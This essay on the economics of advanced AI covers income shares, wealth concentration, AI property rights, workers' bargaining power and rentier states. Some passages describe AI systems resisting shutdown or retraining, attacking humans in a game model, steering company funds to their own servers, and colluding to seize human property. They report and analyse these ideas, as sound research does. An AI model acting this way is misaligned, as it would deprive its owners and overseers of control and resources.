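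### How much income goes to chips and data centers

Information-technology companies earned about 30 percent of the profits of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in the year to late 2026, up from less than 20 percent before the pandemic. These companies employ relatively few people. Alphabet, which owns Google, earned about six times as much as the retailer Walmart in 2025 with fewer than a tenth as many employees. When income moves from a company like Walmart to one like Alphabet, labor's share falls even if AI hasn't replaced any workers.

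If technology companies' shares of S&P 500 profits also held for all domestic corporate profits, technology profits would have grown from less than 1.8 percent of national income to about 4 percent. That growth would account for roughly half or more of the increase in the profit share from 9 to 13.2 percent. This estimate is rough, and the true figure could be higher or lower, because the S&P 500 figures include profits from abroad, omit private companies, and classify Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which own many of the largest data centers, outside technology.

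Income from compute is still small, whereas in the long run of Restrepo's model nearly all income goes to the owners of compute. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had AI chips equivalent to about 40 million H100s in late 2026. If their owners rented all of them out around the clock at October's price of $2.74 an hour, they would collect about $960 billion a year before paying for the chips, buildings, electricity and staff. That is 0.8 percent of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion.

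Some of today's profits also depend on the building boom continuing. Suppose a data-center company pays $10 billion for chips that cost $3 billion to design and make. The chip maker reports a profit of $7 billion that year, while the buyer spreads the cost over five years and deducts $2 billion. Their combined profits rise by $5 billion before the chips bring in any revenue. If the buyer purchases the same amount every year, by the fifth year it deducts $10 billion, and the two companies together lose $3 billion a year unless customers pay enough for the computing.

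Competition could also shrink the profits. Jason Draho of UBS Global Wealth Management expects that companies such as Nvidia may face more of it in the coming years. Cheaper chips would cut Nvidia's profits, but they would also lower the cost of replacing a worker with AI.

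## Who owns the resources, and what changes if AI systems do

If wages shrink to a small part of income, people will live mainly on what they own and what others give them. In Restrepo's model, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of compute. Today people own the compute, mostly through companies. But some AI systems already spend money on their users' behalf, and some scholars want to let AI systems own property.

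### How people's wealth is divided

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent held no stocks in 2022.

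If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would be as unequal as wealth is now. Trammell and Patel expect a wider gap, because poorer households own assets that should gain less value. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, usually their own home, and a cheap house in Kansas City doesn't help make chips or robots. Company shares should gain much more, but the Gini coefficient for share ownership is well over 0.9. Ownership of private companies is even more concentrated, and these companies have grown from 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19 percent.

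Homeowners also own some land, which would become more valuable if data centers and robots needed it. But the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of a home's value comes from the building and its neighborhood. Owners of natural resources receive only about 5 percent of the world's income. Trammell and Patel expect that share to stay low for a long time, although they agree with Korinek and Suh that scarce resources would eventually matter far more.

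Poor countries would also find it harder to catch up. For about 75 years they have grown faster than rich ones on average, because imported equipment and know-how made their workers much more productive. Once machines do all the work, each country's income would depend on how much capital it has. Mineral wealth would help only a little, and foreigners own much of it, including about half of South Africa's.

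### Whether the gap would keep growing

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth becomes more concentrated with each generation unless wars or reckless heirs interrupt the process. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. When rich people buy more hammers than there are workers to use them, each hammer earns less and each worker earns more, so the process corrects itself. This correction stops when tools can operate without workers.

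Differences in saving would then matter more and more. Suppose two families have equal fortunes that earn 10 percent a year. One reinvests 80 percent of its income and the other 20 percent. After 50 years, the first family would be about 17 times as rich as the second. Trammell and Patel add that rich investors often earn higher returns, partly because they can buy into young private companies. Today a person who inherits nothing can start saving from wages, but in a fully automated economy a family that spent its capital could never earn it back.

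The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that labor's share would fall to zero. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he points out that endless growth in capital would require a very high return. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and investors want a 3 percent net return, a machine has to earn 33 percent of its price every year, however many machines already exist. If it earns less, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital receiving 70 or 80 percent of income.

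Even then, most income would depend on ownership. Because new hardware does more for the same money, old hardware loses value quickly, and the amount of computing can keep growing after the amount invested has levelled off.

Albrecht's stronger objection is to Trammell and Patel's main remedy, a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital. He argues that workers would end up paying it, because people save less if the tax cuts their return, and firms then have to pay more for capital. Suppose firms spend $40 of every $100 on capital and $60 on labor. If the tax makes capital 10 percent more expensive, firms pay an extra $4 for it, and wages have to fall by about $4, or 7 percent. But his calculation covers only wages. At first the tax raises about as much as workers lose, so a government could undo most of the harm by giving them the revenue.

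A tax on investors' returns can raise wages instead of lowering them once machines can do every job and land is scarce. In the long run of Korinek and Suh's model, a person earns what it costs to rent a machine that does the same job. That rent is $10,000 a year for a $100,000 machine when investors need a 4 percent return. If the government takes half of their return, they need 8 percent before tax, so the rent and the wage both rise by $4,000, to $14,000. Investors build fewer machines, which leaves more land for each worker, and landowners bear the loss.

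Others think the worry about inequality is misplaced. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* asks whether it would matter who owned the robots if they could satisfy every material desire. Ownership would still matter, because robots that could feed everyone would do so only if somebody paid or their owners chose to. Stratechery is more convincing when it expects people to keep wanting other people's work, though that demand protects incomes only if customers have money to spend.

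Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* treats lasting rule by a few rich people as a narrow range of outcomes, a "tiny shoreline" between total annihilation and plenty for all. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that inequality would grow without limit under Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but says a very small tax could keep everyone comfortable. He is more concerned that they take human ownership for granted. *on owning galaxies* also disputes that today's property rights would survive the arrival of far more capable AI.

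### An economy that people and machines share

*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek 2018) treats people and machines alike, whereas economists usually treat people as consumers and machines as tools. In the paper, both supply work and consume output, which takes the form of food and housing for people and electricity, repairs and replacements for machines. Either population grows if it gets more than it needs to maintain itself and shrinks if it gets less.

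In his simplest version, output is

Y = T^α × (a × P + b × N)^(1 − α)

where T is land or another fixed factor, P is the number of people, N is the number of machines, and a and b measure how much work each does. The exponent α is the share of output that goes to the owners of T. A combination of people and machines can last if output exactly covers what both need. Korinek calls the set of the best such combinations the Malthusian frontier, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until it reaches the limits of the food supply.

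Suppose T is 100, α is 0.5, and a machine does four times as much work as a person. Each person and each machine needs one unit of output.

| People | Machines | Output | Wage per person | Machines' part of land rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.50 | – |
| 133 | 67 | 200 | 0.25 | None |
| 100 | 200 | 300 | 0.17 | 44% |
| 0 | 400 | 400 | – | 100% |

The first 67 machines produce more than they use, so the land can support 33 more people. After that, each extra machine uses more than it adds, so the number of people the land can support falls. If machines did only as much work as people, each one would take a person's place from the start. In this example, a machine has to do more than twice as much work as a person to benefit people.

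Wages don't cover people's needs in any row. The economy in the second row supports the most people, but each person earns only 0.25 in wages and receives another 0.75 from land rent, so someone without land would starve. By the third row, machines own 44 percent of the land, and the human population is only as large as it was without machines.

The last row describes Korinek's economy, in which machines produce only for machines. He uses it to reject the idea that an economy needs people to buy its goods. Machines generate demand for power and spare parts. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, a second 2018 presentation, he adds that they don't have to be conscious to do so. He shows that such an economy is feasible, but not that it is likely.

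Korinek finds that if machines keep getting more productive, human wages and the human population both fall toward zero, with three exceptions. People survive if they keep all the fixed factors, if machines have no use for the fixed factors that people's goods require, or if machines need something that only human labor can produce. The second exception is hard to believe for land and energy, and AGI rules out the third, which leaves only human ownership of the fixed factors.

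The prediction about population depends on people having more children whenever they can afford to, which richer societies have stopped doing. The predicted division of income doesn't depend on that assumption, because people without land or machines have to live on a wage that falls as machines multiply, however large the population is.

### Spending money without owning it

The second row of the table fits two legal arrangements. Either people own the machines, or the machines are free but own nothing except their labor, a condition Korinek calls "emancipated but broke". In both cases a machine gets only its upkeep. The outcome in his model depends on who controls how the output is used, and legal title is only one source of that control.

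Suppose an AI system runs a company that earns $100 million a year and persuades the board to spend $90 million on servers for its own use. The shareholders own the servers but receive only $10 million. They can still replace the AI system or sell the company, provided they understand what the system is doing and have an alternative. Korinek sees an early form of this in technology companies whose shareholders have little control over the companies' growing wealth. Conversely, an AI system with its own bank account controls very little if somebody can switch it off at will.

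### How long it would take AI systems to overtake people

Even a small initial holding can grow into a large one if its owner saves more than others do. Suppose AI systems start with 1 percent of all wealth, and every dollar of wealth earns 10 percent a year. People reinvest 30 percent of their return, so their wealth grows by 3 percent a year. AI systems reinvest 90 percent, so theirs grows by 9 percent. The two are equal when

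99 × 1.03^t = 1 × 1.09^t

which gives t = ln 99 / ln(1.09 / 1.03), or about 81 years. People would by then be 11 times as rich as at the start. They wouldn't have lost any money, but they would face a bidder for land and energy with as much wealth as all of them together.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. It assumes that the government spends the tax revenue and invests none of it.

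| Change | Years until holdings are equal |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| AI systems start with 0.1% of wealth | 122 |
| AI systems earn 15% a year | 47 |
| People reinvest 60% of their return | 165 |
| People reinvest 90% of their return | Never |
| Yearly tax of 2% on AI systems' wealth | 115 |
| Tax of 50% on everyone's return | 158 |
| Tax of 50% on AI systems' return only | 318 |
| Tax of two thirds on AI systems' return only | Never |

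A tax works better if people keep the proceeds as capital. If the government takes 4 percent of AI systems' wealth each year and invests it in a fund for people, AI systems' share of total wealth levels off at 37.5 percent. With a 2 percent tax, their share reaches half after 131 years and levels off at 68 percent.

The example also assumes that everyone saves at the same rate. If a tenth of human wealth belonged to people who reinvested 90 percent, their fortunes would grow as fast as the AI systems', and AI systems would never own more than about 9 percent of the total. Nearly all the rest would eventually belong to those savers. Zvi writes that AI systems would end up with all the capital if the law let them own any. This follows only if AI systems save or earn more than even the thriftiest people. He considers that obvious because the best investors would be AI systems, but people could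 hire the same systems to invest for them.

A constant 10 percent return is a generous assumption when land is scarce. At 5 percent, holdings would become equal after 158 years instead of 81.

### What the law allows

Under American law an AI system is property. Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an AI system therefore can't make an enforceable contract, so a customer can take its work and refuse to pay. If the customer does pay, the AI's owner can keep the money. The owner can also forbid the deal or delete the system.

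Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, so courts there cannot grant it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also prevent AI systems from owning property or running companies.

A ban on AI personhood doesn't stop an AI system from directing a company, which is a legal person and can own things. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that someone could set up a limited liability company, bind it to follow a program's decisions and then withdraw, leaving the program in charge. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. More simply, a human director can approve whatever the AI recommends, which requires no new legal theory.

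AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, can already make payments. In 2025 Visa and Mastercard announced services that let agents buy things with a customer's card, and in February 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced digital wallets for agents, with spending limits. Anthropic let its model Claude set prices and order stock for a small shop in the company's office in 2025, and the shop lost money. In each case the money belongs to a person or a company, which can take it back.

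Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, ask what institutions markets would need if agents carried out long plans with little supervision. For example, if an agent orders $50,000 of goods and its user disowns the order, the seller has to find out whom to sue. An agent with its own assets could pay the bill, so even people who don't care about AI's interests have a reason to consider letting it own property.

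### The case for giving AI systems property

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, want AI systems to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, for the sake of human safety. They expect AGI systems to have some goals that people don't share, so companies will want to switch off or retrain the systems, which will want to prevent this.

They model the conflict as a game in which each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would be better off if neither did.

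A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because after a successful attack no court would remain to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as an hour of compute in exchange for work on a vaccine. In the model, each side gains 3 from every trade. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking, and both can keep trading.

The argument has two weaknesses even if people always have something to sell. First, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Contract rights therefore make peace possible but don't guarantee it. Second, the calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more trades, but if each trade is worth 1 percent less to both sides than the one before, even endless trade is worth only 300. With one trade a day and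 a discount of 5 percent a year, endless trade is worth about 22,000, so the argument works if trade is frequent or valuable enough.

There is evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases both groups had something to offer, and neither could expect to replace the other with cheaper labor.

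Salib and Goldstein concede that their plan fails if people have nothing that AI systems want. People could sell their land and other resources for a while, but once AI systems had bought them all, people would have only their labor left to trade. Salib and Goldstein hope that comparative advantage will keep that labor valuable long after AI is better at everything. The shortage of compute that Noah Smith describes would keep it valuable. But in the staples example, a worker who wastes scarce material isn't worth hiring even for free, and selling resources to AI systems would make that situation more likely.

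Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues for the same rights because they would support economic growth. Workers who can't keep what they earn have little reason to work hard or invent things. The end of Russian serfdom, for example, raised industrial output by 39 to 86 percent. AI systems with their own goals might hold back effort for the same reason. The comparison is uncertain because a company can retrain an AI system that shirks, an option landlords didn't have with serfs.

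Windfall Trust accepts that AI systems might consume half of all resources but argues that faster growth would eventually more than compensate people. If AI systems' rights raised growth from 2 to 3 percent a year, people would break even after 71 years. This assumes that AI systems' share stays at half. If they save more than people do, their share keeps rising, and people may not catch up before it rises further. Windfall Trust proposes taxing large fortunes, whoever owns them.

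Zvi objects that AI systems could respect each other's property while agreeing to seize people's, as powerful groups have often done to rich minorities. Salib and Goldstein describe how the Portuguese Inquisition targeted wealthy Jewish merchants for their money. They use the example to show why AI systems would need legal protection, but people who owned a great deal and could no longer defend it would be in the same position as the merchants.

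### Income, reserved resources, taxes and public ownership

Korinek suggests three policies for a world in which machines and people compete for fixed factors: a guaranteed subsistence income, resources that only people may own, and steering technology toward helping people. The first two would take only a small share of output if AI is very productive. If each machine in the Malthusian frontier example did forty times as much work as a person instead of four, the land could support 100 people and 3,800 machines, and the people would use only 2.6 percent of output. Their wages would cover about 1 percent of their needs, so nearly all of their income would have to come from land or transfers.

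A guaranteed cash income can fail if the price of necessities rises. An income of 1.5 staples a day buys the staple maker's daily food when compute costs 1.5 staples, but only 60 percent of it when the price of compute falls to 0.5 staples. To prevent this, the government would have to tie the payment to the price of food and housing or give people the resource itself.

Reserving land or energy for people avoids this problem. It also keeps data centers from bidding for the reserved portion, as a limit on their energy use would. But people must not be able to sell their share permanently, or the poorest will do so in a bad year and have nothing afterward. Korinek therefore proposes restricted property rights. A sensible compromise would let people lease out their share one year at a time, so that they benefit when demand from AI pushes up the price.

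A tax on compute can help workers directly. When compute costs 1.1 staples, the staple maker must work 19 hours for a day's food. A tax of 0.4 staples raises the cost of compute to 1.5, which cuts her work to three hours. The owners of the material lose the 0.4 that AI owners now pay in tax. If nothing else were scarce, the tax would instead make AI's products more expensive and slow investment.

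Taxes on all capital would raise more money but be easier to avoid. Trammell and Patel calculate that at returns of 5 percent a year, investors who put all new investment into a low-tax country would need about a decade to have twice as much capital there as in a high-tax one. At 100 percent, they would need a year. A worldwide agreement would prevent this, but a country that refused to join could attract so much capital that the others could no longer put pressure on it.

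Land can't move abroad, so a tax on natural resources avoids the problem of capital flight. Trammell and Patel consider such a tax inadequate because it can't raise more than the resources earn, which is now about 5 percent of income. That is too little to equalize wealth, but it could pay for a good minimum income. If the economy grew tenfold, 5 percent of its income would equal half of today's total income.

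A tax on consumption discourages saving less, and Zvi reports that the economist Tom Holden prefers it. But it would be a poor choice if AI systems owned property. In the accumulation example, people spend 70 percent of their return and AI systems spend only 10 percent, so people would pay seven times as much tax on each dollar of return, and the tax would not reduce AI systems' lead in saving.

Public ownership of compute gives people part of its income without the government having to tax it every year. A government could buy shares in AI companies, build its own data centers or ask for shares in exchange for land and grid connections. If a public fund held a tenth of human wealth and reinvested 90 percent of its return, it would limit AI systems to about 9 percent of all wealth, as the thrifty savers did, but everyone would own the fund.

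Such a fund would pay out very little at first. With a 10 percent return, it could distribute 1 percent of its value each year, or about 1 percent of all income from wealth. After 50 years, the payments would be 74 times as large. People who lost their jobs early on would need tax-funded support, and voters would have to resist spending the fund. Public ownership also gives whoever runs the government control over the compute, so how much citizens benefit depends on whether they can hold that government accountable.

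## How people lose bargaining power when their work is no longer needed

Citizens can hold a government accountable only if it loses something by ignoring them, and the same is true of workers and their employer. Bargaining power is the ability to secure a larger share of a deal's value. It depends largely on each side's outside option, which is what that side could get without the deal. AI that can do a person's job improves the employer's outside option.

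### A pay negotiation with a machine in reserve

Economists often model pay negotiations with a formula based on work the mathematician John Nash published in 1950:

w = d + β × (y − d − f)

Here w is the wage, y is what the worker produces, d is what she could get elsewhere, and f is what the employer would have left without her. The amount in brackets is the surplus the two sides gain by agreeing, and β is the fraction she receives.

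Suppose a worker produces output worth 100 and could earn 40 elsewhere, and she and her employer split the surplus equally. If the employer has no substitute, it gets nothing without her. The surplus is 60, so she earns her 40 plus half of that, or 70. If AI can do the same work for 50, the employer can keep 50 without her. That leaves a surplus of only 10, and she earns 45. If the AI costs 30, the employer can keep 70 without her. It won't accept less than 70 and she won't accept less than 40, which add up to more than the 100 she produces, so they make no deal.

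| Cost of AI that does the same work | What the employer keeps without her | Surplus | Her pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such AI | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 80 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 45 |
| 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| 30 | 70 | None | No deal |

When the AI costs 50, the employer never buys it. The worker produces as much as before but earns 25 less because the employer could now manage without her. Even an unreliable AI lowers her wage. If the employer thinks it has a 50 percent chance of working, and would get nothing if it failed, the employer's expected fallback is 25 and she earns 57.5.

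Her pay of 45 is also less than she would earn in Restrepo's competitive market, where her wage would equal the cost of the AI. The bargaining formula applies where rival employers don't bid for her, for example because finding a new job takes months or because her skills suit only one firm.

AI can also reduce what she could earn elsewhere. Suppose other employers get the same AI and her outside option drops from 40 to 20. If the AI costs 50, she now earns 35. If it costs 30, she keeps her job but earns only 25. She can therefore lose her job when only her own employer has cheap AI, but may keep it at much lower pay when other employers have it too.

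### Evidence that the threat lowers pay

In *Robots or Workers?* (2021), Leduc and Liu, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, study this threat in a model of the US economy. A firm pays to create a job opening. If the job stays unfilled, the firm learns what automating it would cost, then either installs a robot or keeps looking for a person. The option to automate makes an unfilled job more valuable to the firm, so it loses less when pay talks fail.

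The threat of automation is strongest in a boom, when workers are hard to find and would otherwise win large raises. It also benefits workers, because firms create more openings when they know they can automate the ones they can't fill.

Leduc and Liu use the model to explain why American wages move so little over the business cycle. Between 1985 and 2018, the ratio of job openings to unemployed people fluctuated about 37 times as much as real wages. Their model reproduces that figure, but gives only about 9 when firms cannot automate. The evidence is indirect because they estimated the model from the same data and never observed a negotiation. Wages also move slowly for other reasons, such as yearly pay reviews.

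Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, used American survey data on individual workers to study whether the threat of automation lowers wages. He found that people in jobs that were easier to automate earned less, even where firms had not adopted the technology, and that their pay rose less with experience. Jobs that are easy to automate may differ in other ways that keep pay low, so this comparison can't fully isolate the effect of the threat.

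Arnoud also found that the threat lowered pay more where unions were stronger. This may be because strong unions had won workers a larger share of the surplus, so those workers lost more when most of it disappeared. Under the bargaining formula, if a strong union wins 80 percent of the surplus, the worker in the example earns 88 without AI and 48 when AI costs 50. If she has little support and gets only 20 percent, her pay drops from 52 to 42. The union member loses four times as much but still earns more.

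The German evidence on unions is different. Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, estimates that workers at an average German manufacturer receive 79 cents of each additional euro they bring in. In East Germany, exposure to robots increased employers' power over routine workers in areas where unions were weak. A strong union may protect its members by limiting when an employer can replace them, which keeps the employer's fallback low. Both results can be right because Arnoud measures pay, while Byambasuren measures the gap between pay and what workers add.

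### What unions have won

Recent disputes over AI have largely been about the employer's right to use a substitute for workers. Hollywood screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023. Under their new contract, studios can't require writers to use AI, or treat AI-written text as source material in a way that reduces a writer's credit. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024. Their new contract raised pay by 62 percent over six years and kept a ban on fully automated terminals.

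Video game actors won stronger protections after a strike that lasted from July 2024 to June 2025. Companies need an actor's consent to make a digital copy of their voice or movements, and actors can suspend that consent during a strike. Without this rule, a company could keep producing new lines in the voices of actors on strike.

In the pay example, a contract that bars the AI raises the worker's pay from 45 back to 70. But it leaves her employer with 30, while a competitor that uses the AI keeps 50. The competitor can cut its prices until the first firm shrinks or closes. This is less of a danger for dockworkers, because their contract covers ports along two coasts and importers can't easily avoid all of those ports. A game studio can more easily lose business to a studio in another country.

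### What a strike is worth

A strike works by making the employer lose more money than it would cost to settle. In the kitchen with five cooks, the meals bring in $224 an hour after ingredients, and each cook earns $24 an hour. If all five walk out, the owner loses $224 and saves $120 in wages, so the strike costs her $104 an hour. If she can replace each cook with a machine for $30 an hour, the strike costs her only $6 an hour per cook, or $30 an hour in total. The cooks then can't win a raise of more than $6 an hour each, even if they all strike together.

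Restrepo ends his paper by writing that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in an AGI economy nobody would miss them. His model implies that such a strike wouldn't reduce the income of the people who own compute. In the earlier example with 100 people and 1,000 units of compute, the economy produces 2,520 sets an hour. If 50 people stop working, output drops by the 60 sets they would have earned, or 2.4 percent. The owners of compute receive 2,400 sets with or without the strike, so they have no reason to offer anything to end it.

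Strikes would keep some value until replacements are ready. If the kitchen owner needs four weeks to install the machines, the cooks can cost her $104 an hour by striking during that time. Workers who do the last jobs machines can't do may even become more powerful for a while. In the earlier example, when AI could write reports but not cook, a strike by half the cooks would have halved the economy's output. Such workers would do well to ask for something that outlasts their high wage, such as company shares or a legal right to part of the profits.

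People can also put pressure on companies by refusing to buy from them. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, but most people pay for what they buy out of wages. A boycott by people who have lost their incomes would do little harm to a company that sells mainly to other companies or to a few rich owners.

### Why governments might need citizens less

Governments also depend on people's work. In their April 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that states and companies invest in ordinary people because people generate taxes or profits, and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or rebelling. AGI would remove the first reason and might weaken the second.

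Suppose a government spends $100,000 on a child's education, which raises her lifetime earnings by $500,000. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the government gets back $150,000. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to $100,000, the government gets back only $30,000. It may still want to educate children, but it would no longer profit from doing so. Drago and Laine apply the same reasoning to the claim that parents will insist on human teachers. They accept that parents would want them but doubt that anyone would have a reason to fund the schools.

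Drago and Laine compare governments that live on AI revenue with rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Oil provides about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, while taxes on all companies provided 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. They suggest watching whether other countries' budgets start to look like those of oil states. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and oil states still need people to run the ministries and the army.

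Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader argument about the economy, culture and the state. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, but also because the systems can't run without them. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence may matter more, and that it's easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

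A government needs people as taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who treats a region badly may lose the loyalty of troops who grew up there. Officials use their judgment when they apply a harsh law. Automated weapons and offices would follow the commands of whoever controls them, and AI surveillance could detect a protest before it grew. The government's fallback in the bargaining formula improves, as the employer's does, because the government loses less when people refuse to cooperate.

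People can lose bargaining power without anyone planning it. Companies would adopt AI to keep up with competitors, and governments to keep up with rival states. A country that refused could preserve its citizens' influence but lose ground to countries that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people live well but have little say in decisions, from a worse one in which they can't secure food or energy.

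They also warn that public payments could make people more dependent. If a government taxes AI companies to support everyone else, citizens rely on the government for income but no longer fund it. The government can then pressure them by threatening to withhold benefits, and they can't respond by threatening to withhold taxes.

The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That is a strong assumption, since people who notice they are losing influence could use what remains to slow AI down, though they would have to notice early and act together. Kulveit and colleagues doubt they would, partly because companies that grow rich from AI could spend some of the money to shape laws and public opinion.

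### Oil-rich states

Drago and Laine's most useful evidence is a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's *From Rents to Welfare*. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and in each, the ruler who took power that decade was still in power in 2014.

| | Early deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | Early deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 |
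|---|---|---|
| Oman (child mortality) | 159 | 9 |
| Equatorial Guinea (infant mortality) | 263 | 109 |

Neither Oman's government nor Equatorial Guinea's needed to tax its citizens, but only Oman's spent heavily on them. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the danger of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion in the south, and public services helped him win people over. The president of Equatorial Guinea faced no comparable threat and shared the oil money with a small circle.

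This supports the view that rulers respond to pressure, but it also shows that a government can treat people well without needing their work. Drago and Laine answer that a ruler who is generous out of fear can stop when the fear goes away, and that drones and surveillance would make an uprising much harder. AI might also make a country so rich that generosity would cost its ruler very little. But Equatorial Guinea could have afforded vaccines and clinics, so low cost alone doesn't ensure that a ruler will pay.

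Norway is the standard example of a country that handled oil well. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019) in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already quite democratic did not. This finding is encouraging for today's democracies, although none of them has ever had to manage without its citizens' work.

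Their example of the Democratic Republic of Congo is weaker evidence. They mention that the country has $24 trillion of untapped minerals, while nearly three quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. But untapped minerals don't bring in government revenue, and decades of war explain much of the country's poverty.

Researchers also disagree about whether a resource curse exists. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to the 1800s. They found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as their income from oil and minerals grew. Researchers who compare different countries, such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark, may mistake older differences between them for an effect of oil.

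Bad government can also make a country look dependent on resources. Suppose two countries each produce $10 billion of oil a year. The well-run country also produces $90 billion of other goods, while the badly run one produces only $10 billion. Oil makes up 10 percent of the first economy and 50 percent of the second. Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte (2008), in *The resource curse revisited and revised*, found that this kind of dependence didn't slow growth once they allowed for its causes, and that abundant resources went together with faster growth.

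Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014), replying to Haber and Menaldo in *The Big Oil Change*, found that oil began to hinder transitions to democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger comes from money that goes straight to the government, and AI revenue would be most like oil revenue where the state owns the compute. Where private companies own it, the government would depend on those companies instead, which might not be any better for citizens.

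Oil states are therefore an uncertain precedent. Research gives some support to the claim that governments with their own income respond less to citizens, but the effect varies with the period and with the institutions a country already had. The more extreme part of the argument remains untested, because the rulers of all these states still rely on people to protect them.

### Why elites shared the vote

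Most countries once limited the vote to men with property. Those men later extended it to poorer people, and economists disagree about why. If they did so because they needed workers or feared them, AGI could remove that reason, though voting rights may be safer if the men had other motives.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. Promising higher spending on the poor wouldn't have been enough, because elites could break the promise once the unrest ended. The vote gave poor people a lasting say over taxes and spending, which made the promise believable. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen (2014) found support for this in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, a study of Europe between 1820 and 1938. Governments were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in other countries.

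The same reasoning suggests that a government with automated security forces would be under less pressure to share power. But Acemoglu and Robinson's theory is about people who could not yet vote. Most adults in democracies now can, and taking that right away would require a decision that many officials, judges and soldiers might resist. Their resistance would matter less if AI had already replaced most of them.

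Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive because they needed taxes and soldiers. Britain, for example, extended the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30 in 1918, during a war for which it had conscripted millions. Drago and Laine cite an older example from a study by MacInnes and colleagues (2024). Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford the best weapons. Cheaper iron later let rulers arm large numbers of ordinary men, and inequality fell. But Assyria and Rome were unequal societies whose armies also used iron weapons, so military technology can explain only part of how equal a society is.

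Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) offer a more hopeful explanation in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*. When few people can vote, a politician can win by giving favors to a small group, but as the electorate grows, favors become too expensive and it works better to offer something everyone uses, such as clean water. As British cities grew in the 1800s, many wealthy people wanted sewers more than they wanted favors, so they gained from a wider vote. This motive doesn't depend on fear, and it could survive AGI if rich and poor still needed the same public services. It would weaken if the owners of AI could buy their own security, medicine and clean surroundings.

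Competition between politicians also helped women win the vote. In *Forging the Franchise*, Dawn Teele (2018) finds that politicians supported women's suffrage when they faced close contests and expected to win women's support, and when women had organized a large movement. Women did not have to threaten a revolution, although their countries needed the work that many of them did.

### Power that doesn't come from work

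In a democracy, a vote counts the same whatever the voter earns, so people without work could elect a government that taxes compute and pays everyone an income. Their number would grow as AI took over more jobs. For this to last, officials and security forces would have to obey whoever won the election, even if the people who controlled the AI systems disliked the result. Voters would also need information that neither AI companies nor the government controlled. Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them what the law means and which policies to choose.

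Property rights don't depend on work either. Shareholders collect dividends and landowners collect rent whether or not they work. But courts would have to keep enforcing the claims of people who had become much weaker than the owners and users of AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge (2025) about the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to industrialists despite starting from a strong position. That example is partly reassuring, because many aristocratic families kept their estates for generations after their influence had faded. However, the new industrial elite also wanted secure property, so it had its own reasons to uphold the law.

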